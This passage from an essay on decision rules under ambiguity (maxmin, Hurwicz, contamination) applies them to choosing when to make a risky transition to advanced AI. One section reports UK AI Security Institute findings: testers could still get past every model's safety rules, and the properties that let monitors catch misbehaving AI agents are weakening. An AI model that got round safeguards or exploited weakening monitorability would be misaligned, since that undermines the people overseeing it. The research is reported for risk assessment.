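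Climate scientists already report their findings in roughly this form. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose best estimate is that the planet warms by 3°C when carbon dioxide doubles. The panel has high confidence that the figure is likely to lie between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. Separating confidence from the estimate is useful because the two can change independently. *Confidence in probabilistic risk assessment* points out that new data can make experts surer of a model without changing its best estimate.

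Roussos and colleagues apply the method to hurricane insurance. In their simplified case, ten models put the yearly chance of a strike on a Florida town between 0.0061 and 0.0092, with a weighted average of 0.0072. On a $100,000 policy, the average implies a minimum premium of $5,720. Underwriters who distrust the average sometimes double the probability, which raises the premium to $6,440. With moderately high stakes, the confidence method selects the interval from 0.0068 to 0.0076, and the top of that interval gives a premium of $5,760. This gives the insurer some protection in case the average is too low, without adding an arbitrary safety factor.

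The same construction in the small model gives the following dates.

| Set | h | k | p0 | Worst-case date (years) | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference values | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 23.9 | 88.6% |
| Middle ranges | 0.002–0.005 | 0.04–0.10 | 0.15–0.3 | 24.8 | 78.5% |
| Example ranges | 0.001–0.01 | 0.02–0.20 | 0.1–0.5 | 20.3 | 54.4% |
| Slower progress admitted | 0.001–0.01 | 0.01–0.20 | 0.1–0.5 | 0 | 50.0% |

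As the required confidence rises, the delay first lengthens slightly, then shortens, then disappears. A tiny extension of one parameter's range causes the last change. The answer changes most in the outermost sets, where there is the least evidence.

This is a real problem for using ranked sets here, because the stakes push the planner outwards. Hill's main version of the rule measures the stakes by the worst outcome an option could have. Every transition date could end in catastrophe, so every date calls for the same, very wide set, and the ranking does no work. The planner is back to defending one boundary. (Hill allows other measures of the stakes, and a planner could choose a less cautious link between stakes and confidence, but either choice needs its own defence.)

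Roussos and colleagues also explain that the nested sets are easier to build with a best model at the centre and a reliable ranking of the others, usually based on their past performance. Without a ranking, the planner can add models in order of their distance from the centre, and statistical methods can sometimes supply a centre if there is no best model. In the worst case, the planner has only the full range of model results, which may itself warrant only low confidence. If a decision requires high confidence, the planner then needs a set wider than that range, perhaps one that includes every probability from zero to one. Forecasts of a transition that has never happened seem close to this worst case.

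### Evidence on the ranges for AI

Published figures for the transition risk of advanced AI differ widely. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten, well below Gan's 25 and 75 percent. The figures are not quite comparable, since Ord's covers a whole century and Gan's describe a scenario. But a planner who wants the set to include every serious published view would have to raise the top of the range for p0 above 0.5.

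Ord put the total risk from all sources at about one in six over the century. If AI and the other dangers are independent, Ord's figures imply a background hazard from the others of roughly 0.0008 a year, slightly below the bottom of the example range. The top of the range has no comparable basis, although nothing in the historical record excludes it.

The risk-reduction rate k is the hardest parameter to estimate, because even its sign is uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has published evidence pointing both ways. Its first trends report, in December 2025, included an encouraging result on safeguards against misuse. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time expert testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose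 from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement, though they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 interviews with experts, warned of AI systems becoming harder to oversee. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported results from the institute's own tests. Many of the properties that allow a monitor to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. An accompanying post, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says that alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, "is not solved".

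Neither finding can be converted into a value of k. The hours testers spend measure how hard a system is to misuse, and monitorability measures how easily people could catch a system misbehaving. The chance of catastrophe depends on both and on much else, so the 40-fold gain does not imply a 40-fold cut in risk, and the decline in monitorability does not prove that preparation is failing.

The December results make it hard to exclude a k of zero or below. If k were −0.02, a transition risk of 20 percent would grow to 30 percent after 20 years of waiting. Allowing such values makes the worst-case date zero, but it is already zero once k can be as low as 0.01.

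The plausible values of k depend on what developers do during the wait. The institute measured successive generations of models while companies were racing to improve them, so its results are evidence about k for a civilisation that postpones the final step but keeps building more capable systems. If developers stopped increasing capabilities and worked only on safety, k could be positive even though oversight has been getting worse. A planner should probably use different ranges for these two kinds of delay, and the evidence so far is mostly about the first.

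### Testing whether a set is plausible

One way to check the size of a set is to ask how well a statistician could tell its members apart from data. Suppose a statistician has a century's record and must decide whether the yearly hazard is 0.001 or 0.01, choosing the higher figure if a catastrophe has occurred and the lower one otherwise. The chance of error is 10 percent if the lower figure is right and 37 percent if the higher one is. The average, 23 percent, is the detection-error probability, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A longer record helps only a little. Because the record stops at the first catastrophe, even the best possible test would be wrong 15 percent of the time.

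The set should include models that data could hardly distinguish from the reference model and exclude those that data could easily have shown to be false. Balter and Pelsser turn this idea into a formula in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*. They imagine a statistician testing the reference model at some future date, and derive the radius of the set from the test's two error rates, the chance of wrongly rejecting the reference model and the chance of wrongly keeping it. People can then discuss these error rates instead of an abstract radius. The method works less well for k and p0, because without observations any test is a guess and cannot exclude anything.

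The other check works backwards from the recommended choice. For many cautious rules, that choice would also maximise expected value under a single probability distribution, the worst-case distribution. Barnett and colleagues compute this distribution for their climate policies and check whether it is plausible, following advice that the statistician I. J. Good gave in 1952. If it looks absurd, the set of parameter values is too wide or the planner is too cautious.

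For the pair A and B, the worst-case date of 29.6 years is the best date for someone who gives A a probability of 57 percent, which few people would call absurd. For the full example ranges, the worst-case distribution puts all its weight on the corner where all three parameters take their bad values. A yearly hazard of 0.01 would have given civilisation a 45 percent chance of getting through the past 80 years, so the historical record doesn't count heavily against it. A k of 0.02 means preparation takes 35 years to halve the transition risk, which is slow but plausible. But the planner should be wary of treating all three bad values as certain at once.

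### Possibilities that no set lists

Every method so far assumes that someone can describe the alternatives. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that describing them is the main difficulty for advanced AI. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined, and note that analysts cannot assign probabilities to events they cannot describe. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Writing and assessing more scenarios moves events from the unimagined group to the imagined one, though Carpenter and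 colleagues accept that some will always remain unimagined.

The IPCC has used a simpler method, which is to report a lower probability than the model results suggest. Roussos and colleagues describe how it took temperature ranges that covered 90 percent of model results and reported them only as "likely", meaning a probability above 66 percent, to allow for things the models leave out. They would prefer the panel to keep the 90 percent probability and state lower confidence in it, so that readers could see where the doubt comes from.

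In the timing problem, a planner who reserves some probability for unlisted dangers must also guess where those dangers lie, because that determines how the best delay changes. At the reference values, an unknown background danger that adds 0.002 to the yearly hazard shortens the best delay from 23.9 to 15.9 years. An unknown danger in the transition itself lengthens it to 27.6 years if the danger raises p0 from 0.2 to 0.25 and preparation can reduce it at the usual rate. If preparation cannot reduce the new danger, and the danger cuts the chance of a safe transition by the same proportion at every date, the best delay does not change.

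## The worst-case rule and the direction in which it moves the date

The maxmin rule comes from statistics, where Abraham Wald recommended it in 1950 for problems in which no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1986; journal version 1989) gave the rule the kind of foundation that Savage had given expected utility. It is the most cautious of the rules for choosing under ambiguity. In the small model, whether this caution makes a planner wait longer, as people often assume, depends on which parameter is in doubt.

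### The rule and its axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler start, as Savage did, from conditions on a person's preferences between acts. Anyone who meets their conditions behaves as if they had a set C of priors and gave each act f the score

J(f) = min E_P[u(f)], taken over all priors P in C

where u is a utility function and E_P is the average under the prior P. The person then picks the act with the highest score. Expected utility is the special case in which C has only one member.

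In the timing problem, the acts are dates, and utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a date's score is its lowest chance of success. Strictly, C must also contain every mixture of its members, but this doesn't change the score, because an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it.

Most of the conditions are familiar. The person can compare any two acts, ranks them consistently, does not change preferences abruptly, and never prefers an act that is worse in every state. The two new conditions concern mixtures, in which a lottery such as a coin toss decides which act to carry out.

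One of them, certainty-independence, requires that a person who prefers act f to act g still prefer f after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third act whose result is the same in every state. Expected utility theory requires this for any third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the requirement because mixing with an uncertain act can work as a hedge, which may help g more than it helps f.

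The other is uncertainty aversion, which requires that if a person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Ellsberg's urn, for example, holds an unknown mix of red and black balls. A bet on red and a bet on black look equally attractive, but tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

Hypotheses A and B offer a similar hedge. Making the transition today guarantees a 50 percent chance of success, and waiting 117.6 years guarantees 31 percent. A coin toss between these two dates guarantees 60 percent, because each date does well where the other does badly. (The planner doesn't need the coin, since simply waiting 29.6 years guarantees 70 percent.)

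These axioms don't determine which priors belong in C, so the set, like Savage's single prior, need not have any connection to the real world. Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer a second reading, in which C is the set of distributions that are actually possible in a statistical problem. Their axioms then lead to Wald's criterion, but the planner has to supply the set.

### How each parameter moves the date

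When each parameter has its own range, the worst-case date depends only on the bad corner, where h and p0 are highest and k is lowest, because the chance of success at every future date falls with h and p0 and rises with k. *A Solvable Two-dimensional Optimal Stopping Problem in the Presence of Ambiguity* (Alvarez and Christensen, 2019) proves a similar result for payoffs that depend on two randomly moving quantities. If the payoff always rises or always falls with each quantity, the worst case stays at one extreme, and the problem reduces to an ordinary one without ambiguity.

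The hopeful end of each range therefore has no effect on the date. A planner who thinks h lies between 0.001 and 0.01 chooses the same date as one who thinks it lies between 0.009 and 0.01. Evidence that the background might be safer than anyone had thought would not change the plan unless it also lowered the top of the range. With the other example ranges unchanged, lowering the top of the range for h from 0.01 to 0.005 moves the worst-case date from 20.3 to 45.8 years.

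In the next table, one parameter at a time is uncertain and the others keep their reference values (h = 0.003, k = 0.06, p0 = 0.2). The middle columns give the lowest chance of success for two fixed dates, today and the reference date, 23.9 years from now.

| Parameter in doubt | Worst case today | Worst case at 23.9 years | Worst-case date (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 88.6% | 23.9 |
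| h, up to 0.01 | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.6 |
| p0, up to 0.5 | 50.0% | 82.0% | 39.2 |
| k, down to 0.02 | 80.0% | 81.5% | 21.4 |
| All three | 50.0% | 54.3% | 20.3 |

Uncertainty about the background hazard shortens the delay, because it makes waiting look worse without changing the value of an immediate transition. If h could be as high as 0.015, the planner would make the transition today.

Doubt about today's transition risk lengthens the delay. It lowers the worst-case chance of success by 30 percentage points for an immediate transition, but by less than 7 for a transition in 23.9 years, because preparation will have removed most of the extra risk by then. Each doubling of the highest p0 the planner considers possible adds 11.6 years, up to a maximum delay of 50.7 years when the planner considers it possible that an immediate transition is certain to fail. The delay is limited because the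 planner still trusts preparation to lower the risk at the usual rate.

Doubt about k can lengthen or shorten the best delay, because the delay rises and then falls as k decreases. If k could be as low as 0.04, the best delay rises to 26.3 years. If k could be as low as 0.023, the delay falls back to 23.9 years, and at 0.012 it is zero. The worst-case rule therefore favors an early transition when the planner is very pessimistic about safety research.

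The effect of doubt about one parameter also depends on which others are in doubt. With p0 known to be 0.2, allowing for k as low as 0.02 shortens the delay by 2.5 years. If p0 might be 0.5, the same doubt about k lengthens the delay from 39.2 to 67.2 years, because preparing for a transition that dangerous is worthwhile even if progress is slow. If p0 is known but h and k are both in doubt, the planner goes ahead today.

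When all three parameters are in doubt, the worst-case rule gives nearly the same date as when none is. At the bad corner, waiting 23.9 years gives a 54.3 percent chance of success, and the worst-case date improves on that by only 0.1 percentage points. That doesn't make the reference date robust, because the pressures to wait and to hurry happen to cancel for these ranges. The previous section showed that raising the top of the range for p0 to 0.75 is enough to double the delay.

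When the pressures do not cancel, protecting against the worst case lowers the chance of success if the reference values are right. Suppose a planner worries only about h and makes the transition after 5.6 years. The guaranteed chance of success rises from 75.0 to 81.0 percent, but if the reference values are right, the chance of success is 84.3 percent instead of 88.6. A planner who worries only about p0 waits 39.2 years, which raises the guarantee from 82.0 to 84.7 percent and lowers the chance of success by only 1.4 points if the reference values are right.

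### Doubt about what success is worth

When the years before the transition also count, at v each against V for success, the best date is

T* = (1/k) × ln[p0(h + k)/(h − v/V)]

A lower V reduces the total expected value of every date, so the worst case is the lowest V in the set. A lower V also raises v/V, which makes the denominator smaller and the delay longer. At the reference values, a planner who follows the worst-case rule and thinks success is worth between 500 and 10,000 years of present life acts as if it were worth 500, and waits 42.2 years instead of 24.5. If the range reaches down to 333 years, the planner never makes the transition.

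Doubt about the value of present life has the opposite effect. If V stays at 500 years at today's quality, but life before the transition might be only half as good as it is now, the worst case halves v and the delay falls from 42.2 to 30.7 years.

These effects occur only if v is above zero. If v is zero, years before the transition have no value and V multiplies the value of every date by the same amount, so doubt about V does not change the chosen date. Doubt about the background hazard h can also outweigh doubt about the value of success. If success might be worth only 500 years but h might be 0.01, the delay is 9.3 years.

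### Two opposite results about investment

Economists have studied this kind of choice for decades as optimal stopping. A firm decides when to build a factory, a worker when to accept a job offer, a struggling business when to close. In each case, the action is hard to reverse, but the decision-maker can delay it. When the odds are known, the standard theory implies that more risk leads to longer waits, because someone who waits can act if things go well and hold back if they go badly.

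Economists who replaced known odds with sets of priors got two results that seemed to conflict. Nishimura and Ozaki found in a study of job search that ambiguity makes a worker accept a lower wage and stop looking sooner, but in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2002) they found that ambiguity makes a firm wait longer before investing.

The investment result concerns a firm that owns a patent and needs a factory to use it. Next year will bring either a boom or a slump. Suppose that the factory costs 100 and, ignoring interest, would earn 150 next year in a boom and 50 in a slump, so that next year's profits justify building it only in a boom. If the lowest plausible chance of a boom drops by ten percentage points, the worst-case expected profit from building now falls by 10. The worst-case expected profit from waiting falls by only 5, because a firm that waits will not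 build in a slump. Ambiguity therefore reduces the value of building now more than the value of waiting, which makes the firm more likely to wait.

Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, reconciled the two results by separating ambiguity about what happens while the decision-maker waits from ambiguity that remains after they act. If acting resolves all the ambiguity, a larger set of priors always leads to earlier action. If the result of acting is itself ambiguous, that ambiguity pushes towards later action, and the overall effect depends on which of the two ambiguities has the stronger effect.

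Their numerical example shows the first case. An investor can pay 145 for a project now worth 100. In each of the next two periods the project's value rises or falls by half, and the investor values money received one period later at a fifth of its value now. Suppose the project's value has risen once, to 150. Investing now brings a certain gain of 5, while investing after a second rise would bring a gain of 80. At even odds, waiting for that gain is worth 8, so the investor waits. If the chance of another rise might be as low as one in four, waiting is worth only 4 under the worst prior, so the investor invests immediately.

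In the second case, the project yields uncertain profits for years after the investment. Miao and Wang show that, for one standard family of priors, more ambiguity makes the investor wait for better conditions, as Nishimura and Ozaki had found. When ambiguity is total, the option to wait becomes worthless in both cases, so the investor goes ahead as soon as the project would cover its cost under the worst assumptions about the future.

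Some later work states the first case as a general rule. Alvarez and Christensen call it conventional wisdom that ambiguity speeds up decisions, and prove it for a broad class of problems. In *A Class of Solvable Multidimensional Stopping Problems* (2019), they also show that each increase in ambiguity shrinks the set of conditions in which waiting is best. Both proofs assume that ambiguity doesn't change the payoff from acting, but in a technological transition it does.

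A person who stops early out of ambiguity aversion can look exactly like a pessimist. Riedel (2007), in *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity*, proves that a worst-case decision-maker stops at the same time as an ordinary Bayesian with one particular prior from the set, provided that the set meets a condition on how beliefs fit together over time. In the small model, with the example ranges, that Bayesian is certain of the bad corner, so someone who sees a planner wait 20.3 years can't tell whether the planner is guarding against ignorance or expects the worst.

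### Which case a transition resembles

Miao and Wang's model of a business deciding whether to close is the nearest match. Doubt about how its market will develop if it stays open makes the business close sooner, while any doubt about what it could earn elsewhere makes it wait longer. Similarly, a civilisation in a dangerous period does not know how dangerous it is to stay as it is (h) or what it would be moving to (p0 and V).

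The transition has both kinds of ambiguity. Making the transition does not resolve the planner's ignorance about whether it will go well, so the rule that ambiguity speeds up decisions does not apply. The rule would apply if the planner knew the transition risk exactly and were ignorant only about background dangers, which seems unlikely for a technology that nobody has used before.

In the small model, preparation reduces both the transition risk and the doubt about it, whereas the closing business's outside opportunity does not become less ambiguous while the business waits. With k at 0.06, a range for p of 0.1 to 0.5 today narrows to about 0.02 to 0.12 after 23.9 years. Doubt about p0 therefore justifies only a limited delay. Doubt about V does not shrink in this way and can postpone the transition for ever.

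Doubt about the risk-reduction rate, k, can move the transition date in either direction. Because k has no effect on a transition made today, doubt about it is doubt about the benefit of waiting. Lowering k can therefore turn a decision to wait into a decision to go today, but never the reverse, so Miao and Wang's rule about whether to stop now or continue holds here too. But k also determines when waiting stops being useful, and a somewhat lower k can delay that moment and so lengthen the planned wait of someone who still has a reason to wait.

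In the small model, the planner also fixes the date in advance and cannot learn. When learning is the reason for waiting, ambiguity again has no consistent effect on how long to wait. In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017), a person can bet on an urn with known contents or on a more doubtful one, and can pay to study the doubtful urn first. More ambiguity makes the person study longer up to a cutoff, past which the person skips the study and immediately takes the bet with the known odds. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, by Auster, Che and Mierendorff, reports a similar pattern. Compared with a Bayesian, its worst-case decision-maker tends to gather too much information when uncertainty is modest and may stop too early when it is high.

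### An experiment on waiting

In *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity*, Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort (2013) tested how people actually behave in such situations, in a laboratory at Tilburg University. Their paper, for a 2014 conference of the American Economic Association, uses a problem very like the small model with doubt about h alone.

Each participant watched the value of a project grow on a screen. It started at €9.80 and grew by about 3 percent a second. At any moment the project could vanish and leave the participant with nothing. A participant who clicked "invest" before it vanished received its current value minus a €10 cost. The growth corresponds to the gains from preparation, and the vanishing to a background catastrophe.

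In every round, the computer chose one of two rates at which the project could vanish, without revealing which. The experiment had four versions, and each of the 76 participants played only one, for 30 rounds. After the session, the experimenters picked one round at random and paid participants for it. In the benchmark version, participants knew that the rate was either 5 or 10 percent a second, with equal probability. In the "risk" version, the two rates were 4 and 11 percent, again with equal probability. In the "ambiguity" version, the rates were 5 and 10 percent, but the experimenters told participants nothing about their probabilities. In a milder version, they told participants that the probability of the high rate was between 20 and 80 percent.

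The theory predicts that people will wait longer in the risk version. A project that survives for a while probably has the low rate, and this becomes clear sooner when the two rates are further apart. The same effect makes the average background hazard fall over time. In the ambiguity version, someone who follows the maxmin rule acts as if the project had the high rate, and invests sooner.

About half of the projects in the first three versions vanished before the participant invested, so averaging only the observed investments would have left out many of the most patient decisions. Della Seta and colleagues corrected for this with a method from survival statistics. The predictions here assume moderate risk aversion.

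| Version | Participants | Predicted value at investment | Observed value at investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 18 | €13.94 | €13.61 |
| Risk | 18 | €15.68 | €15.48 |
| Ambiguity | 19 | €12.19 | €15.14 |
| Mild ambiguity | 21 | – | €13.83 |

The predictions for known odds were very accurate, but the prediction for ambiguity was in the wrong direction. Participants who knew nothing about the probabilities waited significantly longer than those in the benchmark version (p = 0.007). Participants in the mild version waited about as long as those in the benchmark.

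Della Seta and colleagues conclude that the results are inconsistent with ambiguity aversion, but they suggest how ambiguity-averse people might have produced them. Each second the project survives is good news, and people with vague beliefs may give such news too much weight. They also point out that nobody played both an ambiguous and an unambiguous version. Earlier experiments by Fox and Tversky found ambiguity aversion only when people could compare the two.

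The first explanation would matter for the timing problem, because a civilisation that has survived for decades without a catastrophe also receives good news every year and could become too relaxed about the background hazard in the same way. But the groups were small and the stakes were a few euros, so the results are weak evidence about how governments would behave.

Field evidence points the other way. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options* (Izhakian and Yermack, 2014) examined 63,244 decisions by 19,192 employees to exercise their stock options. Employees held their options longer when the share price was volatile, and exercised them earlier when the odds of gains and losses were harder to estimate. Volatility had about 2.5 times as strong an effect as ambiguity. An employee who exercises an option and sells the shares knows exactly what they will get, so this is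 the case in which Miao and Wang predict that ambiguity leads to earlier action. The study is weak evidence about people who remain in doubt after they act.

### Does precaution mean delay or speed?

The usual argument for delay is that the new technology might be catastrophic and nobody can say how likely that is, so a careful society should wait until it knows more. In the small model, this is doubt about p0, and it lengthens the wait from 24 years to 39. But the argument treats the present as safe. If h were zero, the chance of success would keep rising forever, and waiting longer would always be better.

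The case for speed is that people are already in danger from war, pandemics and ordinary ageing, so waiting is also risky. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a person can stay safe by refusing to play, which the patient can't do by refusing surgery. In the small model, doubt about h cuts the wait to under 6 years.

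Each argument is valid for the parameter it concerns but leaves the other danger at its reference value. A planner who assumes the worst about only the technology or only the background has therefore not applied the worst-case rule to the whole problem. Assuming the worst about both, with k known, gives a delay of 20.9 years, about 3 years shorter than with no doubt at all.

Real-world haste is weak evidence that decision-makers are following the argument for speed. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that standard option theory predicts delay when a technology is extremely uncertain, yet the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race in which each side tries to act before the other. A government in such a race may hurry even if its own worst-case analysis favors waiting.

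For a single planner with a known k, the best date depends almost entirely on the ratio of p0 to h, because h is much smaller than k. If doubt multiplies both by about the same factor, the date hardly moves. When doubt raises p0 from 0.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.5, the delay returns to exactly 23.9 years if h might be as high as 0.0081, 2.7 times its reference value. With a lower ceiling on h, precaution means waiting longer than 23.9 years, and with a higher one it means going sooner.

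## When the worst case is hopeless: the Hurwicz rule and other remedies

The maxmin rule can select a date only if the worst case depends on the date. Within the example ranges it does, because preparation makes the transition somewhat safer even under the worst combination of values. With slightly wider ranges, the rule can fail to select a date, or can select one that depends on a number nobody can justify.

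### Three breakdowns of the worst-case rule

Suppose the planner can't rule out that the transition is certain to fail and that no preparation will help, so the ambiguity set includes p0 = 1 with k = 0. In that worst case, the chance of success is zero at every date. The maxmin rule therefore ranks waiting 20 years and waiting 500 years equally, although 20 years gives the better chance under every combination in the example ranges.

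An almost hopeless hypothesis may do more harm than a hopeless one, because the rule then does select a date. If h could be 0.01, p0 could be 1 and k could be as low as 0.001, the worst-case date is 95 years away and guarantees at least a 3.5 percent chance of success. If the reference values are right, waiting that long lowers the chance of success from 88.6 to 75.1 percent. As the lowest possible k approaches zero, the date approaches 100 years and the guaranteed chance of success approaches zero.

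Even without such extreme values, the date is very sensitive to the edge of the set. We saw that lowering the smallest k from 0.02 to 0.01, with the other example ranges unchanged, eliminates the delay. The next table adds values between these two.

| Lowest k in the set | Worst-case date (years) | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20.3 | 54.4% |
| 0.015 | 14.9 | 51.7% |
| 0.012 | 7.9 | 50.4% |
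| 0.01 | 0 | 50.0% |

The transition risk halves in 35 years if k is 0.02 and in 69 years if k is 0.01, and no existing data could distinguish the two values. The protection is also small compared with the possible loss. By going today instead of waiting 20.3 years, the planner gains 1.7 percentage points at the new bad corner but loses 8.5 points if the reference values are right.

The maxmin rule breaks down in a third way when the transition could lead to something worse than extinction, such as a permanent tyranny whose subjects would be better off never having lived. So far every catastrophe has counted as zero, but this outcome counts as less than zero. If the set includes a hypothesis under which survivors of the transition end up in such a tyranny, every transition date has a negative worst case. Never making the transition scores zero, so the maxmin planner never makes it. This holds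 even if the tyranny is only slightly worse than extinction and the hypothesis is barely possible.

"Never" looks safe here because background catastrophes are still treated as no worse than extinction. If a war could lead to the same tyranny, waiting forever would have an equally bad worst case. Bostrom's rule of thumb "maxipok", which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* criticises on other grounds, avoids the problem by maximising the chance of any outcome without an existential catastrophe. But it treats extinction and permanent tyranny as equal failures, ignoring the difference that worried the planner.

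One response is to treat these results as a warning that the set of priors may be poorly chosen. Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, regards worst-case methods as shortcuts for generating priors to examine, and thinks analysts should discard any that "obviously make no sense". A prior that makes failure certain would probably be discarded, but this still wouldn't tell the planner when to make the transition.

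### Giving the best case some weight

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule in February 1951, in a three-page discussion paper. The planner scores each date by a weighted mix of its worst and best results:

H(T) = α × (lowest S(T) in the set) + (1 − α) × (highest S(T) in the set)

At α = 1 this is the maxmin rule, and at α = 0 only the best case counts. (Some authors attach α to the best case instead.)

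The good corner of the example ranges (h = 0.001, k = 0.20, p0 = 0.1) gives the highest chance of success at every date. The best date is 15.0 years away at that corner, 20.3 years away at the bad corner, and 17.8 years away with α = 0.5. The choice of α hardly matters here, because moving the date from 15.0 to 20.3 years changes the chance of success by less than a quarter of a percentage point at either corner.

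That is a coincidence of these ranges, whose two corners favour similar dates. If the set contains only hypotheses A and B, the planner makes the transition today when α is below 0.42, waits 15 years when α is 0.5, and waits 29.6 years when α is 0.57 or more.

In both examples a more cautious planner waits longer. Huang and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, found the opposite in an investment problem, where greater aversion to ambiguity makes the investor more eager to stop. Their investor escapes the uncertainty by stopping, whereas a civilisation that makes the transition does not. (Their investor may also later want to abandon the original plan.)

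Adding the hopeless hypothesis sets the first term of H(T) to zero at every date, leaving

H(T) = (1 − α) × (highest S(T) in the set)

Any α below 1 now gives the good corner's date, 15.0 years. This breaks the tie, but a planner who puts 99 percent of the weight on the worst case chooses the same date as a pure optimist. Because the dates tie in the worst case, even a tiny weight on the best case determines the choice.

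The planner's decision then depends heavily on the most optimistic value in the set. Extending the range for k up to 1, roughly the figure in Gan's scenario, cuts the delay from 15.0 to 4.6 years. If a single optimist persuades the planner that p0 could be below 0.5 percent, the delay falls to zero.

The planner can limit the optimism by using different sets for the two terms, as the general formula in *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) allows. Suppose the planner takes the best case from the middle ranges of the earlier confidence table, where the most favourable values are h = 0.002, k = 0.10 and p0 = 0.15. If the worst case is hopeless, the delay is then 20.3 years, but the planner also has to justify the narrower set.

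The Hurwicz rule handles a fate worse than extinction in an all-or-nothing way. Let success be worth 1, and suppose the successor state could be anything from that good to W times as bad. The good corner now supplies both the best and the worst case, because it gives the highest chance of reaching the successor state. The score is

H(T) = (1 − α − αW) × (highest S(T) in the set)

so the planner waits 15.0 years if α is below 1/(1 + W) and never makes the transition if α is above it. At α = 0.5, everything turns on whether the worst successor state is more bad than success is good.

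### Breaking ties, diluting doubt and excluding hypotheses

A planner who dislikes relying on the best case can keep the maxmin rule and add a second step for ties. Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, study someone who decides what information to give an audience without knowing what else the audience may learn. They first keep the policies with the best worst-case result, then choose among them using a best guess about the world. In the timing problem, the hopeless hypothesis makes all dates tie, so the planner chooses using the reference values and delays for 23.9 years.

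Lexicographic maximin, or leximin, is another tie-breaker, and it needs no best guess. When two options tie in their worst states, leximin compares their second-worst states, and so on. With the hopeless hypothesis added to the example ranges, it next compares the options at the bad corner, and the delay returns to 20.3 years. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) considers a condition that applies directly to the hopeless case: adding states in which all options do equally well should not affect the choice. Leximin satisfies this condition. Maxmin violates it, and so does the Hurwicz rule, whose date moved from 17.8 to 15.0 years at α = 0.5. Leximin works on a finite list of hypotheses, so the planner must first reduce continuous ranges to such a list.

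Contamination, which gives the alternatives a small weight e, avoids the tie because a hopeless alternative leaves the reference date of 23.9 years unchanged. This assumes that the reference model deserves most of the weight. Contamination also limits the influence of a fate worse than extinction. If the alternative differs from the reference model only in that survivors reach a state W times as bad as success is good, the planner still makes the transition after 23.9 years as long as e is below 1/(1 + W), or about 9 percent for a state ten times as bad.

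The planner can also leave out hypotheses that seem too improbable. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an artificial agent that keeps its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95 percent. It then guards against the worst of these models.

Suppose a planner assigns a probability of 50 percent to the reference values, 24 percent to A, 20 percent to B and 6 percent to certain failure. A 70 percent share keeps only the reference values and A, and the worst-case date is 67.6 years away. A 90 percent share adds B and brings the date forward to 29.6 years. A 95 percent share also includes certain failure, so all dates tie. The method needs probabilities for the hypotheses, and many planners turned to the maxmin rule to avoid assigning them. It then discards some of the information those probabilities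 give about the tail.

The remedies differ more when failure is nearly certain than when it is certain. The table adds one hypothesis (h = 0.01, p0 = 1) to the example ranges and gives the delay to the nearest year.

| Rule | Certain failure (k = 0) | Nearly certain failure (k = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin alone | No answer | 95 |
| Ties broken by the reference values | 24 | 95 |
| Ties broken by the next-worst hypothesis | 20 | 95 |
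| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | 15 | 20 |
| Contamination, e = 20% | 24 | 25 |
| Added hypothesis excluded | 20 | 20 |

Tie-breaking works only for exact ties. If preparation helps even slightly in the worst case, the worst case again determines the date, and the delay jumps by 70 years or more. The Hurwicz rule and contamination avoid this jump because they always give weight to other hypotheses. Contamination seems the best of these remedies for a planner who has a reference model worth trusting. Without one, the planner must either rely on optimism or justify a boundary on which hypotheses to consider.

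### The axioms behind the Hurwicz rule

Maskin sets out the conditions from which the mathematician John Milnor derived the Hurwicz rule in 1954. The choice must follow a consistent ranking that doesn't change when new options appear. An option that is better in every state must rank higher. Neither the labels of the states nor the units of utility can matter. Small changes in the results must not cause sudden reversals. Splitting one state into several identical ones must make no difference, a condition that Maskin thinks best captures complete ignorance. If we replace the condition about units with one requiring that an even mixture of two best options also be best, we get the maxmin rule.

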